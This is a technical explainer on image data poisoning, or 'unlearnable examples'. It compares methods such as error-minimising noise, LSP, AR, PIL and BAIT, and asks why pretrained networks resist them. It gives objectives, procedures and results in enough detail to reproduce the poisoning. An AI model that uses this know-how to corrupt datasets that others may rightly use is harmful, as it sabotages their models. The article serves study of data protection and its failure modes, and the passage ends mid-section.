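# Binding image perturbations to wrong labels by bi-level optimisation: design choices and failure modes

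## What does it mean to poison images so that a model cannot learn from them?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the trained machine-learning model behaves. One form of it adds perturbations to the images in a dataset, which are small changes that people are not meant to notice. A model trained on the altered images fits them well but does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples, and most present the technique as a way for people to keep their pictures out of other people's models.

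Several methods compute the perturbations by bi-level optimisation, which nests one problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the perturbed images, and the outer problem adjusts the perturbations according to how that model behaves. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed BAIT, a version whose outer problem ties perturbations to the wrong labels for their images. An older method, error-minimising noise, uses the correct labels and is easier to explain first.

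### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has ten labels, including bird, frog and truck. Its images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. A neural network combines these numbers using adjustable weights and produces one score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

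Training needs a measure of error, usually cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label. If a three-label model produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog, softmax converts these to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is then 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a frog. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the right label approaches one.

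A gradient step then improves the weights. The gradient records how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and the step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this update many times on small batches of images. We can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image to lower or raise the loss. Methods that use a model to craft perturbations depend on this gradient.

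Training can start from random weights or from pretrained weights, which were learned from other data. Training that starts from pretrained weights is called fine-tuning. Li and colleagues use its most thorough form, in which every weight can change and a new final layer has one output for each label in the new dataset.

The perturbations have to stay small. The common limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 8, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range, but all 3,072 values can change at once and in different directions, which leaves plenty of room for a pattern. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) takes the limit from earlier research on adversarial examples (images altered so that an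 already trained model misclassifies them), on the grounds that people do not perceive changes of this size. Its settings for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, allow 16/255.

Limiting how much each pixel can change can greatly weaken the poison. CUDA applies a different image filter to each class, and Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, describe a severe trade-off between its image quality and its poisoning effect. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measure this trade-off in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. The original CUDA changes CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 22/255 on average, and a network trained on the resulting images classifies 24.74% of clean test images correctly. When they clipped the changes to 8/255, accuracy rose to 87.45%, not far below the 91.45% of a network trained on untouched images.

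### Two aims of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's predictions on a few chosen inputs, from availability poisoning, which degrades the model on all inputs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated targeted poisoning in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They retrained the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, with a single altered image added to the training set. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and the network mislabelled the target every time. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average, from 99.5%, so an owner running ordinary checks would notice nothing wrong. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, extended targeted poisoning to networks trained from random weights by looking a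 few training steps ahead, a technique BAIT later adopted. In their example, the poisoned network labels a parrot "dog" but still classifies an eagle, an owl and a lovebird correctly.

In computer security, "availability" means that a system is usable when someone needs it, and an availability attack takes that away. NIST traces availability poisoning to early attacks on security software, including one on spam filters. The attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate emails, and filters that learned from these messages began to block real mail. Unlearnable examples are a form of availability poisoning because they are meant to make a whole dataset useless for training.

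Shafahi and colleagues consider it a weakness that such attacks are easy to detect. A model that fails everywhere will score badly on any decent test set. This is a drawback for a saboteur, but it may not be for someone who wants strangers to stop training on their photographs. Liu and colleagues describe the purpose as removing the incentive for unauthorised use.

Image poisoning with either aim usually leaves the labels unchanged. A perturbed picture of a frog still looks like a frog and still carries the label "frog". Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. It suits people who post pictures online, because they control the pixels but not how a stranger will label the pictures.

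### Protector and trainer

Whether the procedure counts as an attack depends on who runs it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses of perturbations, describe how researchers recast availability poisoning as a way to protect personal data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) shows this shift in progress. It presents its method as a poison, but also suggests that social media companies could use it to make scraped user photos useless to face recognition systems. The older terms are still used, and Liu and colleagues list "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as other names for unlearnable examples.

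Papers name the two parties inconsistently. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, call the person who perturbs their own photos the attacker and the company that trains on them the defender. Liu and colleagues reverse the two terms. It is simpler to speak of a protector, who perturbs and releases the data, and a trainer, who later trains a model on it. These names don't imply that either party is in the right, since someone could run the same code to corrupt a dataset that others had every right to use.

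Huang, Ma and colleagues assume that the protector can perturb the images only once, when they go online, and can neither change them afterwards nor interfere with training. The trainer then picks the network, the starting weights and the training method. The trainer may also process the images before training, for example by compressing them or running software meant to remove perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress that this arrangement favours the trainer, because a perturbation that a scraper has already collected must keep working against every later model, including those invented after the picture went online. The protector also usually gets no feedback, because they have no access to the trainer's model.

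What the trainer lacks is the clean originals. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, the trainer holds the full perturbed dataset but neither the unperturbed images nor the perturbations themselves. They write the protector's goal as

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x), y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta}(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

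The right-hand part describes the trainer, who finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss $\ell$ on perturbed training images. The left-hand part describes the protector, who wants those weights to give as high a loss as possible on clean test images. The protector cannot solve this directly for a deep network, because they do not know which network $f$ the trainer will choose, and working out how an entire training run would respond to each pixel change takes far too much computation. In practice, the protector trains a surrogate model and optimises an easier objective.

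### What counts as success

The standard measure of protection is clean test accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the trainer's model classifies correctly. Lower accuracy means stronger protection. Training accuracy doesn't show how well the images are protected, because a model can score very well on the perturbed images and still fail on clean ones.

The natural baseline for the model's accuracy is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally frequent classes and 1% with a hundred. An accuracy of 15% is therefore close to complete protection on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but is fifteen times chance level on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

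Researchers disagree on whether poisoning should reduce a model's accuracy to chance or to zero. Liu and colleagues sort earlier work into these two camps and prefer chance, with good reason. A model that labels every cat "dog", every dog "frog", and so on around the list has 0% accuracy, yet it separates the classes perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could repair it by renaming the outputs. Accuracy far below chance is therefore evidence that the model has learned something about the pictures. Li and colleagues also treat chance-level accuracy as success for BAIT.

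### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced the method that gave unlearnable examples their name. It uses error-minimising noise (EMN), which lowers a model's loss, whereas adversarial examples raise it. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that less loss corresponds to less knowledge to learn. This holds for cross-entropy, where the gradient on the right label's logit has a magnitude of one minus that label's probability. The magnitude is 0.33 at a probability of 67% and 0.01 at 99%, so an image that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty barely changes the weights.

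EMN looks for perturbations that bring images into this state. It minimises one loss over two sets of variables, the surrogate's weights and the perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The label $y$ is always the true one, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. The procedure alternates:

1. Train the surrogate, a mid-sized network named ResNet-18, for a few gradient steps on the perturbed images with their true labels. Huang, Ma and colleagues use 10 steps for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100.
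2. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through the images. For each one, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shift every pixel value by a tenth of the limit in whichever direction lowers the loss. Cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below a threshold, and otherwise return to the first step.

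The perturbations can be per-image or class-wise. A per-image perturbation is made for a single picture. For this form, the second step repeats the pixel shift 20 times per picture, and the loop runs until the error rate is under 1%. A class-wise perturbation is one pattern shared by all pictures with the same label. It builds up from single shifts over many pictures, and the loop stops at an error rate of 10%. The class-wise form needs only a fifth of the training images and takes about 10% of the time of an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for the per-image form.

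The surrogate is deliberately trained in short bursts. Huang, Ma and colleagues say the perturbations are effective only if the weights get fewer steps than in standard training. This is probably because a surrogate trained for longer would fit the images themselves, and the loss would be low before the perturbations had contributed anything.

They then trained new networks on the final perturbed images. The table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy after training on the original images and after training on the perturbed ones.

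| Dataset | Chance level | Per-image EMN | Class-wise EMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10% | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |

These are large drops, though with the per-image form on CIFAR-100, accuracy stays well above chance. When Liu and colleagues reran EMN on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.45% with clean training data to 24.82%, a somewhat weaker effect than in the original figures.

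Per-image noise can make images unlearnable by lowering the loss, but it doesn't have to. Huang, Ma and colleagues originally concluded that it did, because the loss-raising noise they crafted with 20 gradient steps could not stop a network from learning. According to Liu and colleagues, later work showed that 250 steps are enough to make such noise effective in training too. In a face recognition test with the same perturbation limit, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reports an accuracy of 8% on the protected people, half the figure for EMN.

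Huang, Ma and colleagues call EMN bi-level optimisation, but Li and colleagues object that it alternates between two minimisations. The objection is fair, because each perturbation update lowers the current surrogate's loss without computing how the perturbation would affect a model later trained on it, which is the effect the protector cares about.

The idea that nothing remains to learn is incomplete. The loss is close to zero for the surrogate, which developed alongside the perturbations. A trainer's new network starts from random weights, so its loss on the same images is high at first and it has to learn something to reduce it. Whatever such a network learns is evidently of little use on clean images, though Li and colleagues found that pretrained networks largely escape the effect.

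## Why does a network learn the perturbation, and why does pretraining prevent it?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is absent or useless in ordinary ones. If every photograph of a cow in a dataset shows grass, a network can score well by recognising grass. The perturbations in unlearnable examples are shortcuts that the protector adds on purpose. Researchers can move a perturbation from one image to another and check whether the network's prediction matches the picture or the perturbation.

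Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They added the perturbation from a randomly chosen training image to each clean test image and counted how often the network predicted that training image's label. It did so 96.36% of the time for their own method, perturbation-induced linearization (PIL). For example, a truck with a frog's perturbation was usually classified as "frog". The rate was only 17.97% for robust error-minimising noise (REM), a variant of EMN designed to withstand adversarial training, which trains the model on images altered to mislead it. REM's perturbations may work only in combination with the images they were made for, so "the network learns the perturbation" describes some methods better than others.

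The usual explanation for this preference is that the perturbation is simpler to learn than the objects in the images. Frogs differ in colour, pose and background, so a network needs many coordinated weight changes to recognise them. A pattern that recurs in every frog picture is a much easier way to lower the loss, and once the loss is low, the pictures have little further influence on the weights. The pattern doesn't need careful design. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues added one random pattern per CIFAR-10 class, within the usual limit of 8/255, to every image of that class. Clean test accuracy fell from 94.37% to 10.03%, which is chance level.

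### Do the patterns have to be linearly separable?

A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, scores each label by multiplying every pixel value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A set of patterns is linearly separable if such a classifier can label them all correctly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the perturbations from every method they examined were almost perfectly linearly separable, and suggested that this property was necessary.

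Yu and colleagues also built perturbations directly from this idea, and these are now known as linearly separable perturbations (LSP). As Liu and colleagues describe it, each class has its own Gaussian distribution. For each image in a class, the protector draws a small pattern from that distribution and enlarges it to the size of the image. This requires no surrogate model. Liu and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 this way in 2.5 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for EMN. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 23.92% accuracy, about the same as with EMN.

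Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then found a counterexample. They subtracted each clean image from its perturbed version and trained a linear classifier on the difference. For ten of the eleven sets of perturbations they tested, the classifier fitted the labels with at least 99.9% accuracy. For autoregressive (AR) perturbations, its accuracy was only 39.58%, lower than the 53.88% that a linear classifier achieves on the clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the AR images scored 13.77% on clean test images.

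AR perturbations are also made without a surrogate. Each class has a fixed rule that starts from random noise and computes each value in the pattern from neighbouring values, so two frog pictures get different patterns that follow the same rule. A linear classifier has one weight for each pixel position and cannot easily detect a rule about neighbouring values. A convolutional network such as ResNet-18 slides small filters across the image, so it can detect the rule anywhere, and two convolutional layers are enough to separate the AR patterns. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity may describe effective perturbations better than linear separability. That seems right, but "simple" then depends on the kind of network, and nobody has defined it precisely in a way that covers every method.

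### Mutual information

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to the linear explanation. When EMN perturbs the CIFAR-10 training data, a linear classifier's clean test accuracy drops only from 39.13% to 32.09%, whereas a ResNet-18's drops from 94.45% to 24.17%. If the perturbations were merely linear shortcuts, they should fool linear classifiers most easily. The comparison may be confounded by the random crops and flips in the paper's standard training. Moving a pattern around probably hinders a classifier with one weight per pixel position more than it hinders a deep network.

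Their own explanation relies on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The quantities here are features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. Let $Z$ be the features of a clean image and $Z'$ the features of its perturbed copy. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z, Z') = H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z)$$

where $H(Z')$ is the uncertainty about the perturbed image's features and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the clean image's features. A network that responds mainly to the picture should produce closely related features for the two copies. If it responds mainly to the perturbation, the clean copy reveals less about the perturbed one.

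Zhu and colleagues estimated a mutual information of 0.712 for clean training data, 0.675 for random noise that hardly affected accuracy, 0.640 for EMN and 0.562 for AR. Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78. The rank correlation between linear separability and the fall in accuracy was 0.03 when they measured separability on the perturbations alone and 0.28 on the perturbed images.

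The advantage over linear separability is real but smaller than it appears from these numbers. The correlation of 0.78 includes the harmless random noise, which the separability figures leave out. The correlation in the published measurements is 0.70 on the same nine methods, and 0.57 without the method that Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information.

A correlation of this kind also nearly restates the problem, because any network that relies on the perturbation will compute different features when the perturbation is missing. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues penalised mutual information while crafting EMN. The mutual information estimate fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

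Zhu and colleagues' own method pursues the same goal indirectly, by making the features of all perturbed images in a class as similar as possible. They reason that if each class's features are roughly Gaussian, $H(Z')$ shrinks as the features bunch together. They treat $H(Z' \mid Z)$ as a constant, although changing the perturbations would normally change it too, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it must work. The method does work, with a ResNet-18 ending up at 9.95%.

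Liu and colleagues found a related effect when they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients that different images of the same class produce. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average was between 0.10 and 0.20 for a network trained on clean data and between 0.27 and 0.73 for networks trained on perturbed data, which means that images of the same class had become more interchangeable for training.

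### Induced linearity

Liu and colleagues propose instead that perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which has less capacity to represent the complicated content of photographs. This explanation concerns the trained network, so it could hold even for perturbations that are not themselves linearly separable.

They tested the claim with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value of a test image by one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM works best when the loss changes almost linearly with the image, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of more linear behaviour. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the images perturbed and others on the clean half alone. An FGSM step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more in the networks trained with perturbed images than in those trained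 on the clean half, depending on the perturbation method. AR was near the top of this range, at 25.15 points.

The result is consistent across all eight methods, but FGSM is an indirect test, because a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns will be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it is linear. Liu and colleagues also report that training on PIL images generally makes the network's outputs more sensitive to changes in more directions, which fits either explanation. PIL itself supports their view better, since it evidently doesn't take a deep surrogate to fool a deep network that starts from random weights. PIL crafts perturbations in about 40 seconds using only a linear classifier as the surrogate, and a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images reaches 12.77% accuracy, compared with 92.11% on clean data.

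### Networks can learn about the pictures first

A network with low test accuracy may still have learned something about the pictures during training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved networks after each epoch (one pass through the perturbed training set). They then kept all the layers except the last and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. This gives high accuracy only if the earlier layers compute something useful. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave a baseline accuracy of 35.97%.

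| Perturbation | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| Loss-raising noise from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* | 69.99% |
| Random class-wise noise | 66.79% |
| AR | 58.73% |
| LSP | 43.31% |
| Per-image EMN | 39.56% |
| Class-wise EMN | 34.09% |

With random noise and AR, the useful features appeared in the first few epochs, and later training corrupted them. The gradients that Liu and colleagues measured for AR are consistent with this. For the first four epochs, clean images and AR images pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, but by the tenth epoch the similarity was close to zero. The shortcut can therefore gradually displace features that the network had begun to learn. The starting point therefore matters, because a pretrained network has far better features from the outset.

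### What happens with a pretrained network

Li and colleagues measured how well the older methods protect CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The network reached 84.10% accuracy after full fine-tuning on clean images. The table compares the pretrained network with a randomly initialised one after each was trained on perturbed images. TUE (transferable unlearnable examples) also targets learning without labels, and GUE (game unlearnable examples) uses a generator network to produce the perturbations.

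| Method | Random starting weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| EMN | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |

TUE is among the strongest of these methods against a network that starts from random weights, but it is almost useless against the pretrained ResNet-18. GUE is more effective against that network but fails on other pretrained networks, and the larger ResNet-50 still reaches 71.42% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, EMN lowers the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 55.73% to 55.53%. The older methods keep more of their effect on SVHN, where EMN lowers accuracy from 90.96% to 37.55%, possibly because features learned from ImageNet photographs are less immediately useful for house numbers.

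Li and colleagues tried to fix this by crafting the perturbations on a pretrained surrogate. On CIFAR-10, this barely helped EMN (59.84% accuracy) or TUE (82.65%). It helped REM more, but accuracy was still 56.08%.

To check that the pretrained weights were responsible for the resistance, they replaced the layers of the pretrained ResNet-18 step by step with randomly initialised ones, until nothing pretrained remained. Accuracy after training on perturbed images fell consistently as more layers were replaced, which means the perturbations regained their protective effect. This gradual change suggests that no single layer accounts for all of the resistance.

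They also tracked how far the weights moved during training by adding up the length of the weight change in each epoch, then dividing by the largest total in the experiment to make the curves comparable. A network that started from random weights moved very little on EMN images, as one would expect if the shortcut quickly reduced the loss. The pretrained network moved about as far on EMN images as on clean ones. Its accuracy on clean test images rose together with its training accuracy, so it was learning about the pictures, which the distance alone could not show.

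Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining provides a "semantic-label pathway", a ready path from the content of an image to its label. A pretrained network already computes features that distinguish frogs from trucks, so it only has to connect them to the new labels. The perturbation is therefore no longer the easiest way to reduce the loss.

### Freezing the early layers

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, place the cause earlier in the network. They loaded pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, which processes an image through four successive blocks of layers. They then froze some of the blocks, so that training could not change them, and trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The table gives clean test accuracy for four of the methods they tested. NTGA uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks as its surrogate.

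| Training images | Pretrained, blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Pretrained, blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Random weights, nothing frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.54% | 93.42% | 93.40% |
| EMN | 64.93% | 43.15% | 18.47% |
| NTGA | 67.12% | 14.57% | 11.83% |
| REM | 45.76% | 24.83% | 17.25% |
| AR | 79.27% | 12.41% | 13.91% |

For AR, a network with its first two blocks frozen learns to recognise most of the test images, but one with its last two frozen does no better than a network without pretraining. The exact figure for AR is somewhat uncertain, since Wang and colleagues report 64.05% in their main comparison, where they also freeze the earliest layers. But the direction of the effect agrees with a test by Li and colleagues, who froze one block at a time. Freezing block 1 or 2 increased accuracy for several older methods, and freezing block 3 or 4 decreased it.

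Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying that the frozen early layers filter out the perturbation. They support this with three measurements.

The simplest measurement is the cosine similarity, at each depth of a network, between the features of a clean image and those of its perturbed copy. In a network trained from random weights on perturbed images, the similarity declined steadily from layer to layer. In the pretrained network with frozen early layers, it stayed above 0.98 in the first two blocks and remained high after that. Two feature vectors with a similarity of 0.98 still differ by at least about 20% of the clean vector's length, which could be enough for later layers to use.

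They therefore also measured the size of the difference, which they call the perturbation transfer rate:

$$\text{PTR} = \frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the features of image $x$ at some layer, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. A rate of 0.1 means the perturbation changes the features by a tenth of their original length. The rate grew with depth in the network trained from random weights, but was much lower in the pretrained network from the earliest layers onwards.

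Both measurements compare early layers that trained on the perturbations, and so could adapt to amplify them, with early layers that did not. Neither tests frozen layers with random weights, which might also fail to amplify the perturbations. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the filtering comes from pretraining and how much from freezing.

In the third measurement, Wang and colleagues computed how much power the images and the perturbations have at each spatial frequency. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies to fine detail. Natural images concentrate their power at low frequencies, while the perturbations are relatively strong at medium and high ones. Wang and colleagues argue that early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to low frequencies and so pass little of the perturbation on to later layers.

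This is the weakest part of the argument. Natural images have so little power at high frequencies that almost any noise is relatively strong there. Early layers also detect edges and textures, which contain fine detail. LSP helps test the role of frequency because it enlarges a small pattern into coarse patches with substantial low-frequency power. If frequency were the main obstacle, LSP should remain effective against a pretrained network. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it held up better than EMN, TUE and REM, but the pretrained network still reached 54.20% accuracy, far above the 13.54% reached by a network trained from random weights.

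An experiment with the surrogate further supports the filter explanation. Wang and colleagues crafted perturbations on pretrained surrogates with different blocks frozen, then tested them on a network that started from the same weights and trained only its last two blocks and final layer. When only the surrogate's first two blocks were trainable, the tested network reached 80.11% accuracy. When every surrogate block except the first was trainable, accuracy fell to 28.19%. Evidently, a protector can craft perturbations that pass through fixed early layers by keeping those layers fixed in the surrogate. However, accuracy rose to 45% or more when the tested network started from different pretrained weights, so a protector who doesn't know the trainer's weights gains much less.

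### A ready path or a filter?

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is that the network can already map content to labels, the perturbation has to overpower the content, which BAIT attempts with its wrong labels. If the problem is the early layers, the perturbation has to get past them, which Wang and colleagues designed Shallow Semantic Camouflage to do.

The AR results are hard to explain with a ready path alone. With blocks 3 and 4 frozen, the network started with pretrained early layers and kept its pretrained later ones, yet its accuracy was 12.41%. It still learned the perturbation once the early layers could adapt, even though the path was available. With EMN, the same configuration reached 43.15%, more than twice the 18.47% of the network that started from random weights. Pretraining therefore gave considerable protection against EMN even when the early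 layers were free to change, so the path explanation remains possible for EMN. Quite possibly, both mechanisms operate and their importance depends on the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues' experiment did not include a pretrained network with no frozen layers, so it cannot separate the effect of loading pretrained weights from the effect of freezing them. Li and colleagues' experiment included one, and the older methods mostly failed on it, which shows that freezing is not required. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a small learning rate, 0.001, which may have left the early layers close to where they started, so their filters could have survived without being frozen.

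Other results fit both explanations. Wang and colleagues pretrained a network with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, which forced those layers to compute features that predict the label. They then froze the early layers and trained the rest on EMN images of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 72.04%, compared with 57.71% after ordinary pretraining. They take this to confirm that a stronger filter removes more of the perturbation, but the change also makes it easier for the network to predict the label from the image's content.

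Comparisons between pretraining datasets are similarly ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that all five older methods they tested on CIFAR-10 protected the data less well against a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar pictures, than against one pretrained on house numbers. With EMN, the two networks reached 48.58% and 28.33% accuracy respectively. Related pictures could provide either a more useful path or a better-adapted filter. The pattern reversed for EMN when CIFAR-100 was the protected dataset, with the network pretrained on house numbers reaching 62.57% and the one pretrained on CIFAR-10 reaching 33.67%.

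A more decisive test would keep the pretrained early blocks frozen and give all the later blocks random weights. This would preserve the filter but remove most of the ready path. The filter would be the better explanation if accuracy after training on perturbed images stayed high, and the ready path would be the better explanation if accuracy fell towards chance. Repeating the test with frozen random early blocks would show whether the early blocks need to be pretrained or only frozen.

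Another useful experiment would be to fine-tune a whole pretrained network on EMN images at several learning rates, then measure the perturbation transfer rate. If the perturbation reached the later layers at full strength and the network still classified by content, the early layers could not be acting as a filter. If higher learning rates both increased the transfer rate and restored the protection, that would suggest that the early layers do act as a filter, and that fine-tuning at low rates leaves it in place.

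## Where does the wrong label enter the two nested problems?

EMN crafts the perturbation for a cat picture by lowering the loss for the label "cat". A pretrained surrogate can reach a low loss on that label by recognising the cat, even if the perturbation contributes nothing. Li and colleagues prevent this with BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets). They put the perturbation for one class on a picture of another class, then adjust the perturbation until the surrogate predicts the perturbation's class instead of the picture's.

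### BAIT's objective

BAIT uses class-wise perturbations, so CIFAR-10 needs ten patterns, one per label. Let $x^i$ be an image of class $i$, $y^i$ its label and $\delta^i$ the pattern for that class. The objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\, y^j)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta}(x^i+\delta^i),\, y^i)\big]$$

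The right-hand part is the inner problem, which trains the surrogate on images of class $i$ that carry pattern $i$ and have label $i$. For example, cat pictures carry the cat pattern and the label "cat". This is the same kind of data the trainer will later collect.

The outer problem, on the left, adds pattern $j$ to images of a different class $i$ and changes the pattern to lower the loss for label $j$. For example, the model should classify a cat picture with the ship pattern as "ship". Ten classes allow 90 such mismatched pairs, and Li and colleagues change the rule for choosing $j$ as the optimisation proceeds.

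The protector uses the mismatched images only while crafting the patterns. In the released dataset, every cat picture has the cat pattern and the label "cat". The label "ship" is wrong for a cat picture but correct for the ship pattern, because the released ship pattern appears only on pictures of ships. The outer problem turns that pattern into a signal for "ship" that works on any picture.

A network that relies only on the picture and one that relies only on the pattern can both fit the released data perfectly, and both would have a low loss under EMN. BAIT's outer problem distinguishes them because the first network labels the mismatched image "cat" and has a high loss, while the second labels it "ship" and has a low one. The protector has no control over which network the trainer ends up with, but can look for patterns that make ordinary training lead to the second.

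Li and colleagues tracked the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images while BAIT was running. At first, accuracy rose on both the perturbed images and their clean originals. Later it kept rising on the perturbed images but fell towards chance on the clean ones, as one would expect if the network was shifting from relying on the image content to relying on the perturbations.

BAIT uses a generator network to make each class's pattern, rather than adjusting the pattern's pixels directly. The network turns each training image into a perturbation within the limit of 8/255, and BAIT averages these perturbations over the class. The average also stays within the limit, and it is not specific to one picture.

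EMN's perturbations are more closely tied to their own images than TUE's are. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced TUE, swapped perturbations between CIFAR-10 images of the same class and trained new networks on the result. Clean test accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% for EMN but stayed about the same for TUE (10.67% before the swap and 10.16% after). TUE nevertheless gives almost no protection against a pretrained network. It is therefore not enough for a perturbation to work on any image of its own class, and BAIT also requires it to outweigh the content of images from other classes.

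### A worked example

Suppose a surrogate with three labels produces logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship on a cat picture. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

| Label in the loss | Loss | Gradient size on that label's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (EMN) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Ship (BAIT, before the ship pattern has any effect) | 3.17 | 0.96 |

The surrogate is already right about the cat, so EMN has little left to optimise. To see what happens to the pixels, we can write out the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

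$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ equals 1 for the label in the loss and 0 for the others. With "cat" as the label, the coefficients are −0.16 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for ship, so a change to the image that lowers the loss mainly raises the cat logit. With "ship" as the label, they are 0.84, 0.11 and −0.96, so the change raises the ship logit and lowers the logit for cat, the true class, almost as strongly.

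The direction of the gradient probably matters more than its size. EMN shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount, however small the gradient is. BAIT trains its generator with Adam, which rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. A gradient of 0.16 therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller step than one of 0.96.

The ship pattern has to close a gap of 3 between the cat and ship logits to change the prediction, but the cat perturbation doesn't have to change anything because the prediction is already correct. A surrogate that recognises the training pictures could also meet EMN's error-rate threshold for stopping, even if the perturbations were useless.

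A pretrained surrogate isn't accurate at first, because its new final layer starts from random weights. But its earlier layers already compute useful features, so brief training should be enough to produce the situation in the example.

### Wrong labels before BAIT

Earlier methods also used wrong labels, but in different places. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* includes a class-targeted version of its method, which pushes the images of each class towards one particular other class:

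$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f_{\theta_c}(x+\delta),\, g(y)\big)$$

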